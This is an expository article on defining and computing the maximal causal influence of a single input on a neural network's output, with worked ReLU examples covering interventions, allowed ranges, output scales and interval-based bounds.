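# Maximal causal influence of inputs on neural network outputs

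## What it means for an input to cause an output

The maximal causal influence of an input on a neural network's output is the largest change in the output that can result from setting that input to another allowed value. For example, someone auditing a credit model might want to know how far the score can move if only the postcode changes, and someone testing an image classifier might ask the same about one pixel. The term has no standard definition, but the ideas behind it come from causal attribution (assigning to each input its effect on the output), sensitivity analysis (studying how a model's output varies with its inputs) and network verification (proving limits on the output over a set of inputs).

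Maximising an input's causal influence requires knowing what makes that influence causal. This is easier to settle for a neural network than for almost anything else people study causally, because anyone can inspect every part of the network and rerun it.

### The network as a function

After training, a network is a fixed function $f$. Its input is a list of values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, called features, such as the brightness of one pixel or the value in one column of a table. In a language model, a feature can be a position in the text, and its value is the token (a word or piece of a word) at that position. Between input and output are layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum $z$. In many networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which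 outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The weights are set during training and don't change afterward, so the same $x$ always gives the same $f(x)$. A chatbot may draw its next word at random, but the probabilities it draws from are a deterministic function of the text.

Most networks produce many numbers, so anyone measuring an input's influence has to pick one as the output. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, uses Inception, an image classifier that gives a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The post treats the probability of one category, "fireboat", as the output. The output could also be the category's logit, the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. In a network that predicts a price, it could be the price.

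An input's effect can depend on whether the output is taken to be a logit or a probability. A classifier typically turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by the softmax formula $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If changing a feature adds 3 to every logit, the fireboat logit rises by 3 but the fireboat probability stays the same.

### Setting a feature and observing it

In a dataset of inputs and outputs, an observational comparison of the average output where $x_2$ is high with the average where $x_2$ is low may not isolate the effect of feature 2, because whatever determined $x_2$ may also have shaped the other features. An intervention instead sets $x_2$ to a chosen value $v$ regardless of what would normally determine it. The notation for this, $\text{do}(x_2 = v)$, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

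Pearl works with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs to each variable from its direct causes, its "parents". An intervention deletes the arrows into one variable and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, restate his formula for the distribution that results:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \text{do}(x_i = v)) = \prod_{j \neq i} P(x_j \mid pa_j)$$

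for every combination in which $x_i = v$, and zero for every other combination. Here $pa_j$ stands for the parents of $x_j$. The factor for $x_i$ itself has gone. Ordinary conditioning on $x_i = v$ keeps that factor, and so it shifts the parents towards whatever values tend to produce $x_i = v$. If the variable has no parents there is nothing to cut, and the two distributions coincide, as *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) notes.

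Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, present about the smallest example in which observing an input and setting it give different results. Two binary features are always equal, with half the data at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$, and the function is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In these data the output always equals $x_2$. But setting $x_2$ while leaving $x_1$ alone doesn't change the output, so the mean output is 1/2 after both $\text{do}(x_2 = 0)$ and $\text{do}(x_2 = 1)$.

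The criticism was aimed at SHAP, a software package that divides a prediction among the features. SHAP's theoretical justification called for averaging over the dropped features conditional on the features kept. In this example, conditional averaging assigns the unused feature $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is plus or minus a quarter depending on the input, while averaging without conditioning assigns it zero.

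Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider a different function on duplicated features, $g(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$. Here is how it compares with $f$ on the binary data:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Share of the data | $f = x_1$ | $g = \frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | half | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | half | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 1/2 |
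| (0, 1) | none | 0 | 1/2 |

The two functions make identical predictions on every input that occurs, so measuring accuracy on such data cannot distinguish them. Yet $x_2$ has no influence on $f$ and can change $g$ by 1/2.

$f$ and $g$ differ only on inputs that never occur in the data. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* assumes that interventions can only set inputs jointly to values that have positive probability in the data, which would rule out those two rows. That seems too strict for a question about the function itself, since anyone can submit the input $(1, 0)$ and see that $f$ and $g$ differ there. Whether such inputs should count in a particular audit is a separate question, which the person measuring decides by choosing the allowed range.

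### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, some outside noise with a probability distribution, and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its parents and its share of the noise. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) observes that a feedforward network has this form. The inputs, hidden units and outputs are the variables, and each unit's formula is its function. The noise enters only at the input layer, where it represents whatever process generated the data. That process may well make the inputs correlated.

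The hidden units can then drop out by substitution. Take one hidden unit and one output:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b), \qquad y = a h + c.$$

Putting the expression for $h$ into the expression for $y$ gives

$$y = a \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b) + c,$$

and $h$ has gone. In a deeper network one repeats this layer by layer, from the output backwards, until only inputs remain on the right-hand side. In the diagram, each deleted unit leaves behind arrows from its parents to its children. The effect of $\text{do}(x_1 = v)$ on $y$ is the same before and after, so defining an input's influence never requires opening the network up. (Computing the influence efficiently sometimes does.)

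Treating a neural network as a causal model adds little to causal theory. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) point out that all the variables in such a model are observed, whereas causal models are usually used to predict the effects of interventions that nobody can perform. Harradon and colleagues object that a causal model at the level of single neurons is correct but explains very little to a person, because a neuron seldom corresponds to a human concept. This is a problem for interventions on hidden units, but less of one for interventions on inputs, which usually have a meaning.

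Tull and colleagues also remark that an input to a trained deep network will rarely have exactly zero influence on an output, because the network's layers are fully connected, so the remaining question is how much influence it has. An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues looks at first like a counterexample. They trained a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, on sequences of roughly ten to fifteen numbers. The first three numbers cluster around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other; the rest are noise around 0. The network reached 98.94% accuracy. They then replaced one of the first three numbers at a time with noise around 0 and counted how many of a million test predictions changed. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none, even though the third number is as closely associated with the class label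 as the other two.

They conclude that the network does not use the third position, and they fault integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path between two inputs, for giving that position a positive score. They blame correlations between the inputs, which is hard to accept because integrated gradients depends only on the function, the input and the starting point of the path. Raskutti and colleagues also prove that it gives zero to any feature on which the function does not depend along the path, so a positive score suggests that the output did respond to the third position somewhere. The experiment could easily have missed this response because it tried only replacement values near 0 and counted only predictions that flipped, and an intervention that has no effect is evidence only about the values tried and the output recorded.

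### The individual causal effect

The basic quantity is the difference that one intervention makes to one input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call it the individual causal effect:

$$\text{ICE}(x_i = v;\, x) = f(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, v, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n) - f(x).$$

To measure the effect of setting feature $i$ to $v$, one runs the network on $x$, replaces the value of feature $i$ with $v$, runs the network again, and subtracts one output from the other. The other features keep their original values, which are called the context.

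An input's effect on the output can depend heavily on the context. For $f(a, b) = ab$, raising $a$ from 3 to 4 changes the output by 5 when $b = 5$, by 100 when $b = 100$, and by nothing when $b = 0$. To express the influence of $a$ as a single number, we must therefore specify which values $a$ may take and how to handle the different contexts. One option is to average over the contexts, which leads to the average causal effect. Another is to look for the largest change.

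The common alternative is gradient saliency, the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature at a given input, usually in absolute value. It is the limit of the individual causal effect divided by the size of the change, as the change shrinks to zero, so it describes the function only very close to that input.

### Effect on the model, effect in the world

Everything so far concerns an input's effect on the network's output, but people who ask what a feature "does" often want to know its effect on the outcome that the network predicts. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the textbook example of ice cream sales and drownings. Raising the sales figure can make a model trained on such data predict more drownings, even though ice cream sales have no effect on drownings.

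Conversely, changing an input in the world can change the outcome even when that input has no influence on the network's output. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, $X$ causes $M$ and $M$ causes $Y$, with no other route from $X$ to $Y$. A network that receives both $X$ and $M$ can predict $Y$ perfectly from $M$ alone, in which case $X$ has zero influence on its output.

Cheng and colleagues call the effect of a feature on a model's prediction "inherently association-based", while Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output. They disagree mostly about what $Y$ stands for. Janzing and colleagues state that their $Y$ is the output of the system and not a property of the external world, whereas Cheng and colleagues are concerned with drownings, an outcome in the external world. But "inherently" is too strong, because association enters during training,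 when the data determine the weights. Once the weights are fixed, the individual causal effect describes exactly what happens to the output when one input changes.

The useful part of their paper is a theorem on when the effect on the model reveals a cause in the world. They average the individual effect of switching a binary feature from 0 to 1 over a dataset, and prove that the average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, under these conditions:

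- The independences in the data match those of the true causal diagram.
- The model reproduces the conditional probabilities of the outcome precisely.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is a consequence of the outcome.

In the ice cream case, a model that also received the temperature and met the other conditions would therefore give ice cream an average effect of zero. The conditions are hard to meet. For example, exactly duplicated features break the match between data and diagram. Cheng and colleagues rule out the causal reading entirely if the outcome has an unobserved direct cause with no parent or child among the features.

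Even a perfect predictor does not show how changing an input in reality would affect the outcome. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that uses age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index to give a person's true probability of a stroke within five years, 15%, along with an importance score for each feature. They call it foolish to plan a healthier life from those scores, because changing one feature in reality may well change the others.

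In their loan example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that the application would have succeeded with £5,000 more salary and two pets. The bank decides by this model, so an input that influences the model's output also influences something in the world, the bank's decision. It need not influence repayment, since an applicant could get two pets because of this advice and be no more likely to repay the loan.

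Only the effect on the model can be settled by experiment without any theory of strokes or borrowers. Janzing and colleagues explain why by distinguishing the true feature of an object from the number entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an intervention on the network cuts the link between them. Changing the age on the form does not change the person's age, and the exercise and body mass fields keep their values unless the experimenter edits them too. The experiment requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs cause the output, which is true by construction. Tull and colleagues agree that freely choosing an input is an intervention but "does not rely on any specific causal knowledge". An experimenter can run the same row through a network twice, changing one number, whereas a medical trial has to compare groups because it cannot both give a patient the drug and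 withhold it.

This holds as long as the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose someone asks how the predicted stroke risk would change if the person actually took up running. That would change the body mass input as well as the exercise input. The question is then about the total effect of exercise rather than its direct effect, and answering it takes a causal model of how exercise changes body mass, which running the network cannot provide.

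## Choosing a definition of maximal influence

Maximising a feature's effect over its allowed values gives its maximal influence for one input, and maximising over contexts as well gives its maximal influence for the whole network. Both quantities appear in the literature under other names.

### Local and global maxima

Let $A_i$ be the allowed range of feature $i$, and let $f(v, x_{-i})$ be the output when feature $i$ has the value $v$ and every other feature keeps its value in $x$. The local maximal influence of feature $i$ at the input $x$ is

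$$L_i(x) = \max_{v \in A_i} \left| f(v, x_{-i}) - f(x) \right|.$$

This is the largest individual causal effect at $x$, ignoring its sign. The global maximal influence is

$$G_i = \max_{x_{-i}} \left[ \max_{v \in A_i} f(v, x_{-i}) - \min_{v \in A_i} f(v, x_{-i}) \right].$$

Each allowed context has a gap between the highest and lowest outputs that feature $i$ can produce in it, and $G_i$ is the largest of these gaps.

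If $x$ is an allowed input, then $L_i(x) \leq G_i$. Both $f(x)$ and $f(v, x_{-i})$ are outputs that feature $i$ can produce in the context $x_{-i}$, so they differ by at most the gap between the highest and lowest such outputs, and that gap is at most $G_i$. Equality holds when $x_{-i}$ is the context with the largest gap and $x_i$ is the value that gives the lowest output there, so $G_i$ is the largest local influence over all allowed inputs.

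*Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, by Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, defines exactly $G_i$ for the inputs of a computer program and calls it Range. The published measure closest to $L_i$ is contextual importance, which Främling traces back to his 1992 work in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024). It is the highest output minus the lowest as one feature varies around a given input, divided by the whole range of the output. Before the division, this difference is between $L_i(x)$ and $2L_i(x)$, because the current output lies between the two extremes and is at least half the difference away from the farther one.

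"Maximal influence" can also refer to the feature that influences the output most. Finding it means ranking the features, and the ranking can change with each choice described below.

### An example network

A network with three inputs, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show the differences. It has three ReLU units,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_3 - 1), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\; 10x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\; 10x_2 - 0.5),$$

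and the output $f = 4h_1 + h_2 - h_3$. The first unit stays at zero until $x_1$ and $x_3$ together exceed 1. The other two make the output climb steeply with $x_2$ until $x_2 = 0.05$, where their joint contribution reaches 0.5 and stays there.

At the input $(0.4, 0.02, 0.5)$ the first unit is off, because $0.4 + 0.5$ is less than 1, and the output is $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$. The local influences follow from trying the extremes:

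- Raising $x_1$ to 1 gives $h_1 = 0.5$ and an output of 2.2, a change of 2. Lowering $x_1$ changes nothing.
- Raising $x_2$ to 0.05 or beyond gives 0.5, a change of 0.3. Lowering it to 0 gives 0, a change of 0.2.
- Raising $x_3$ to 1 gives $h_1 = 0.4$ and an output of 1.8, a change of 1.6. Lowering $x_3$ changes nothing.

For the global values, the contexts vary too. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 with $x_3$ fixed changes $h_1$ from 0 to $x_3$, so the gap for $x_1$ is $4x_3$, which is largest when $x_3 = 1$. By symmetry, the gap for $x_3$ is $4x_1$. The gap for $x_2$ is 0.5 in every context.

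| Feature | $L_i$ at $(0.4, 0.02, 0.5)$ | Highest minus lowest output at that input | $G_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 |

$x_1$ has the most influence locally and ties with $x_3$ globally. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, points out that contextual importance in a linear model is the same at every input, so the local and global versions coincide. They also coincide here for $x_2$, whose contribution is nonlinear, because it is enough that the contribution is added to the rest. They differ for $x_1$ and $x_3$ because the value of each determines how much the other can change the output.

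Some methods try only a few contexts. *NeuralSens* (2020) describes one that varies a single input while holding the others at chosen quantiles. If $x_3$ is spread evenly over its range, its quartiles are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and at these values the method would find gaps of 1, 2 and 3 for $x_1$ but miss the gap of 4.

### The allowed range

How far a feature may move probably matters more than anything else in the definition. These are the local influences at the same input under different allowed ranges:

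| Allowed range | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere in $[0, 1]$ | 2 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Within 0.1 of the current value | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Any real number | unlimited | 0.3 | unlimited |

If the features can change only slightly, $x_2$ is the only one that affects the output, but over the full range it has the least influence of the three. Both rankings are valid. A small range suits questions about measurement error or slight tampering, while asking what would have happened to a different applicant requires the full range.

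Widening the range can never make $L_i$ or $G_i$ smaller, since every change that was available before is still available. Mazzucato and colleagues' method accepts only impact measures with this property. However, a wide enough range can make almost any feature look influential. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) object to earlier work that allowed unbounded changes, because the results may be too coarse to be useful. Their system *VERIX*, which computes explanations with formal guarantees, lets features change by at most a stated amount $\epsilon$.

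It's common to take the range from the data. Främling's software, for example, takes each feature's range from the training set unless the user supplies one. This is convenient, but one stray record can then greatly change the measured influence. If $x_1$ never exceeds 0.5 in the training data, its local influence at the example input is zero, and adding one record with $x_1 = 1$ raises it to 2.

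The range affects global rankings as well. One program that Mazzucato and colleagues analyse calculates a traveller's share of the cost of a group holiday. It divides the cost of the accommodation by the number of friends and adds 0.92 times the price of a flight in dollars. The accommodation may cost 500 to 2,000 euros, the flight 50 to 1,000 dollars, and there may be 2 to 10 friends. The exact global influences, calculated from the formula, are 874 euros for the flight, 800 for the number of friends and 750 for the accommodation. If the accommodation could cost up to 3,000 euros, the accommodation's influence would rise to 1,250 and that of the number of friends to 1,200, so the flight would drop from first place to last even though the formula had not changed.

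### Units

Changing a feature's units doesn't change its influence as long as the allowed range changes with them. If we convert $x_2$ from a fraction to a percentage and divide its weights by 100 to compensate, the range $[0, 1]$ becomes $[0, 100]$ and the local influence is still 0.3.

The choice of units becomes a problem when a single step size applies to every feature. If each feature may move by at most 0.1, $x_2$ can go from 0.02 to 0.12 when it is a fraction, which changes the output by 0.3. When it is a percentage, it can go only from 2 to 2.1, which changes the output by 0.01. A single $\epsilon$ is reasonable for pixels, which all share a scale, but it makes little sense for a table with columns for age and income, where each column needs its own range.

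### What counts as a change in the output

Suppose $f$ is the logit of one class in a two-class classifier, with the other class's logit fixed at 0, so that the probability of the first class is $1/(1 + e^{-f})$. Changing $x_2$ can shift the logit by 0.5 in any context, but the resulting shift in probability depends on the other features. Moving $x_2$ across its range takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.62 if $h_1 = 0$, and from 0.982 to 0.989 if $h_1 = 1$.

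Measuring influence in probabilities instead of logits can also change the ranking of features. At the input $(0.4, 0, 1)$ the logit is 1.6. The largest change $x_1$ can make to the logit is an increase of 2.4, and the largest $x_3$ can make is a decrease of 1.6. In probabilities the two features tie at 0.33, because either can lower the probability by that much by switching $h_1$ off, while the increase of 2.4 in the logit raises the probability by only 0.15.

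Even if people mainly care about probabilities, a difference in probability can understate an important change. An increase from 0.982 to 0.989 cuts the probability of the other class by almost 40%, which could matter a great deal if that class is "tumour". Wu and colleagues allow the confidence in a class to be measured before or after the softmax, so a reader has to check which one a reported influence refers to.

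The absolute value in $L_i$ discards the direction of the change. At the example input, $x_1$ and $x_3$ can only raise the output, while $x_2$ can raise it by 0.3 or lower it by 0.2. Only $x_2$ matters to someone who wants to know what could have made the score worse. Reporting the largest increase and the largest decrease separately takes no extra computation, since computing $L_i$ already requires finding both.

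A signed score against a baseline does not measure maximal influence. Främling calls such scores "influence" and uses "importance" for how far the output can move, so his importance is the closer match to maximal influence as defined here. To calculate his signed score, he expresses the current output's height within its available range as a fraction, subtracts a reference level such as 0.5, and multiplies the result by the contextual importance. If $x_2$ were 0.025 in the example, the output would be halfway up the range available to $x_2$ and the score would be zero, although changing $x_2$ could still move the output by 0.25 in either direction. Främling notes that SHAP values might also all be zero for an average input, which he calls a "null explanation". Those zeros would not mean that no feature could change the output.

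When the network's output is used to make a decision, the size of the change may not matter. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" when $f$ exceeds a threshold. At the example input, with a threshold of 1, changing $x_1$ alone or $x_3$ alone can turn a "no" into a "yes", but changing $x_2$ alone can't. With a threshold of 2, only changing $x_1$ can. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses this kind of criterion, counting inputs as a cause if changing them can make a stated property of the output false.

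Features can also be ranked by how little they have to move to change the decision. With a threshold of 0.4, $x_2$ has to move by 0.02, and $x_1$ and $x_3$ by 0.15 each. This ranks $x_2$ first, although its maximal influence is the smallest.

Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero (2026) base a measure called pixel fragility on this idea in *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks*. Their networks consist largely of minimum and maximum operations, and a single unit determines each class's score. A pixel's fragility is how much its value must change for the strongest unit of the opposite class to match the currently winning unit, so sensitive pixels have low fragility.

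Pixel fragility was tested on small chest X-rays by turning pixels grey, starting with those ranked most important, and averaging the predicted probability along the way. This average would stay near 0.8 for a meaningless ranking and fall close to 0.5 for a good one. Pixel fragility scored 0.540, SHAP 0.559 and integrated gradients 0.736. The gap between fragility and SHAP is small and comes from one dataset. Fragility was faster, taking 0.005 seconds per image against 0.220 for SHAP, but it applies only to this type of network.

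If the output takes only a few values, one could count how many of them a feature can reach instead of measuring the distance between them. Mazzucato and colleagues illustrate this with a toy landing alarm for aircraft, which combines the angle of approach with the speed and reports a risk from 0 to 3:

| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angle 1 (aligned) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Angle −4 (not aligned) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

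Changing the angle can move the risk by 3, while changing the speed can move it by at most 2, so the angle has more influence if we measure the distance between outputs. The speed has more influence if we count the distinct outputs, because it reaches three risk levels for an aligned aircraft, whereas the angle reaches only two for a fixed speed. For an alarm, distance seems the better choice, since going from 0 to 3 is worse than going from 0 to 1 to 2. Counting makes more sense when the outputs are categories with no order.

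### The older measure called causal importance

The name "causal importance" has been in use since at least 2002, when Féraud and Clérot published *A methodology to explain neural network classification*. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), one calculates the measure by changing a variable's values in each record while keeping the other variables fixed, then adding up the resulting changes in the output. One then repeats the calculation within each cluster of similar records.

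The measure is causal in the same sense as $L_i$ and $G_i$, since it sets one input and leaves the others unchanged. But it is a sum rather than a maximum, and the two can rank features differently. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 records, one feature can change the output by 4 in a single record and by nothing in the others, while a second feature can change it by 0.1 in every record. If each record contributes its largest change, the totals are 4 and 100, so the second feature looks 25 times as important even though its maximum is 40 times smaller. Computing the totals within clusters helps somewhat, because in a cluster of ten records that includes the unusual one, the first feature's total is 4 and the second's is 1.

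In *An Input Variable Importance Definition based on Empirical Data Probability Distribution*, Lemaire and Clérot (2006) went further in the same direction. They replace a variable's value with values drawn at random from the training set and average the change in the output over all replacements and all training examples. An average is sensible for their aim of selecting useful variables for a model, because a variable that matters in one record out of a thousand rarely improves accuracy enough to be worth keeping.

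### Matching the definition to the question

*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) notes that measuring a variable's importance requires choosing a starting value and a value to change it to. In an explanation of one decision, the starting value is the one in the person's record. The natural measure is then $L_i(x)$, or the largest change in the direction the person cares about. If the decision depends on a threshold, it's more useful to know whether changing the feature could have moved the output across it.

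$G_i$ is useful for auditing a whole model because such an audit covers inputs that nobody has submitted yet. Mazzucato and colleagues apply their analysis to a simplified reconstruction of a calculation from Reinhart and Rogoff's "Growth in a Time of Debt", an economics article widely cited in support of austerity and later found to contain errors. The calculation averages growth rates within each of four countries and then averages the four results. Norway has one observation and the United Kingdom has four. If growth can be anywhere from −20% to 20%, the Norwegian figure can move the final average by 10 percentage points and any one British figure by only 2.5. This disparity is obvious in a formula with eleven inputs but would be harder to see in the original spreadsheet, which had 1,175 observations.

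Safety questions also call for a maximum. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) reject earlier sensitivity measures based on averages because an average can't show that the output never enters an unsafe region. Their "maximum sensitivity" is local, but it lets all the inputs change at once, each by up to $\delta$. In the example network with $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum sensitivity is 0.7, although no single feature can change the output by more than 0.3.

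Proving that a network ignores a feature, such as an applicant's sex, requires showing that $G_i = 0$ over the whole allowed set. The highest and lowest outputs are then equal in every context, so the feature never changes the output. A local influence of zero is not enough, because the feature may still have an effect at other inputs. For example, at $(0, 0.02, 0.5)$, changing $x_3$ has no effect because $x_1 = 0$ keeps the first unit off, but $x_3$ can change the output by 4 elsewhere. Searching many contexts without finding an effect is also not enough, because the proof requires an upper bound of zero on $G_i$.

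The same sensitivity to a single context makes $G_i$ a poor description of what a feature usually does. Suppose $x_3$ is 0.1 in 999 records out of 1,000 and 1 in the remaining record. Then $x_1$ can move the output by only 0.4 in those 999 records, but its global influence is 4. If $x_3$ were 0 in those records instead, $x_1$ would have no effect in any of them, but its global influence would still be 4. Anyone reporting $G_i$ should therefore include the context that produced it, so that readers can judge whether that context is a real danger, rare enough to accept, or impossible.

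## Computing the maximum for one input

To bound the maximum, we first search for a setting of the feature that changes the output a lot. The largest change we find is a lower bound, because the maximum can't be smaller than a change the network has actually produced. We then prove that no allowed setting can change the output by more than a certain amount, which gives an upper bound. A report should include both bounds. If they are equal, we know the maximum exactly. Otherwise, the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty about the maximum.

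### Searching for a large change

The simplest search is a sweep, which runs the network with the feature at evenly spaced values across its allowed range while everything else stays fixed. At the input $(0.4, 0.02, 0.5)$, the example network outputs 0.2. Sweeping $x_1$ over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives the outputs 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2. The largest change from 0.2 is 2, which is the true local maximum.

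If the allowed range is a finite list, trying every value on it gives the exact maximum. For example, trying every token of a 100,000-token vocabulary at one position in a text takes 100,000 runs.

A sweep over a continuous range can miss a narrow peak. Suppose the example network had a fourth unit, $h_4 = \max(0,\; 10x_2 - 1)$, and the output $4h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 + h_4$. The contribution of $x_2$ would then rise to 0.5 at $x_2 = 0.05$, fall back to 0 at $x_2 = 0.1$ and stay there. In a sweep with steps of 0.1, the output would be 0 at every point, so the largest change found would be 0.2, while the true maximum is 0.3.

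A limit on the slope bounds how far the output can rise or fall between the values tried. If the slope never exceeds $K$ in size and the values are $s$ apart, the output between two neighbouring values can be at most $Ks/2$ above the higher of the outputs at those values, and at most $Ks/2$ below the lower. Here $K = 10$ and $s = 0.1$, so the output must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the change from 0.2 is at most 0.7. A step of 0.01 would find the peak and reduce $Ks/2$ to 0.05.

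Gradient ascent moves the feature in small steps, each in the direction that increases the output. Starting from $x_2 = 0.02$ in the original network, where the slope is 10, it reaches 0.05, which gives the change of 0.3. Starting from $x_1 = 0.4$, it never moves because the first unit is off there and the gradient is zero, so it misses the change of 2 that the sweep found. Trying several random starting points helps. The slope is 4 wherever $x_1$ exceeds 0.5, so half of all starting points lead to $x_1 = 1$, and the chance that ten random starts all fail is less than one in a thousand.

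For a single feature in a single context, gradient ascent has little advantage over a sweep. It becomes useful for the global influence $G_i$, where the search also has to find a good context. A crude approach is to draw contexts at random and sweep the feature in each. The gap for $x_1$ is $4x_3$, so if $x_3$ is drawn uniformly from its range, the best of ten contexts gives about 3.6 on average and the best of a hundred about 3.96, compared with a true value of 4. Both methods can miss a unit that switches on only when twenty other features all exceed 0.9. Only one random context in $10^{20}$ would switch it on, and the gradient through the unit is zero while it is off.

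The tool SobolBox, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), combines several of these searches. It spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs, picks the ones with the most extreme outputs, and improves them with numerical optimisers. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation of the property being checked, it reports that the property holds. Its developer accurately calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", since they rest on a lower bound. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems in the same competition, includes violations planted where standard gradient searches have trouble finding them.

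### Checking the breakpoints

With the context fixed, a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in any one feature $v$. The sum entering each first-layer unit is a straight line in $v$, so it crosses zero at most once, and the unit's output is zero on one side of the crossing and a sloped line on the other. Each later layer adds together the piecewise linear outputs of the layer before, which gives sums that are also piecewise linear, and its ReLUs add a bend wherever one of these sums crosses zero.

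A straight piece is highest and lowest at its ends. To find the exact local maximum, we therefore need only check the bends, or breakpoints, and the two ends of the range:

| Feature | Values to check | Outputs | Largest change from 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 2.2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.05, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $x_3$ | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 1.8 | 1.6 |

In a deeper network, an algorithm can find the breakpoints by moving through the range from the lower end to the upper end. It first runs the network at the lower end and notes which units are on. While that pattern lasts, every sum in the network is a known linear function of $v$, so the algorithm can easily calculate the next value of $v$ at which one of them reaches zero. It records the output there, updates the pattern, and repeats these steps until it reaches the upper end.

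The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. A layer of $m$ units can cut each existing piece into at most $m + 1$, so a network with layers of $m_1, \dots, m_L$ units has at most $(m_1 + 1) \cdots (m_L + 1)$ pieces. For six layers of 50 units, that is about 18 billion. A given network may have far fewer, and running the walk for a few minutes is enough to tell whether the search is practical.

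The method also works for max pooling, which is piecewise linear, but not for smooth activation functions. If the network has a softmax output, the logits are still linear on each piece, and the reciprocal of class $k$'s probability is $\sum_j e^{z_j - z_k}$. This is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, so it is convex. The probability is therefore lowest at one end of the piece, but it can be highest somewhere inside, and finding that maximum takes a short one-dimensional search.

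### Proving a ceiling

The breakpoint search handles one context at a time, but there are infinitely many. Ruling out a large change in all of them requires bounds that hold for a whole set of inputs. Such bounds are easiest to understand where we already know the answer, so we use $x_2$, whose true local influence at the same input is 0.3.

Interval propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If $x_2$ can be anything from 0 to 1, then $h_2$ lies between 0 and 10, $h_3$ lies between 0 and 9.5, and $h_1$ stays at 0. The output therefore lies between $0 - 9.5 = -9.5$ and $10 - 0 = 10$, so it can change by at most 9.8 from its current value of 0.2.

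This upper bound is valid but more than thirty times too high. An output of 10 would require $h_2 = 10$ and $h_3 = 0$ at the same time, but $h_2 = 10$ only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_3 = 0$ only when $x_2$ is at most 0.05. Interval propagation tracks the range of each unit separately and ignores that both depend on $x_2$. It loses no precision for $x_1$, because $x_1$ feeds only one unit.

The slope bound multiplies the largest slope by the largest distance the feature can move. The slope of $h_2$ is 10 and that of $h_3$ is between 0 and 10, so their difference has a slope of at most 10. The farthest $x_2$ can move from 0.02 is 0.98, so the bound is again 9.8. The two methods agree because both allow for the output that the network would produce if $h_3$ never switched on, which is $10x_2$. A cruder version of the slope bound ignores signs and adds up the absolute weights along each path, giving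 a slope of 20 and a bound of 19.6.

Xiang and colleagues compute their "maximum sensitivity" layer by layer, allowing all the inputs to change at once by up to $\delta$. For each unit in the first layer, they find the highest and lowest sum that the disturbance allows. Their activation functions never decrease, so the unit's output changes most at one of these two extremes. They then assume that every unit's output in the layer can change by as much as the largest of these changes, and repeat the process for the next layer.

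In the example with $\delta = 0.1$, the three units can change by at most 0.1, 1 and 0.7, so the method treats each as changing by up to 1. The output weights are 4, 1 and −1, so the result is 6. The true maximum sensitivity is 0.7, and plain intervals give 1.4. Most of the excess comes from the first unit, which changes by at most 0.1 but has the largest weight. With more than one layer, the method gives only an upper bound on the maximum sensitivity, although Xiang and colleagues present it as the maximum itself.

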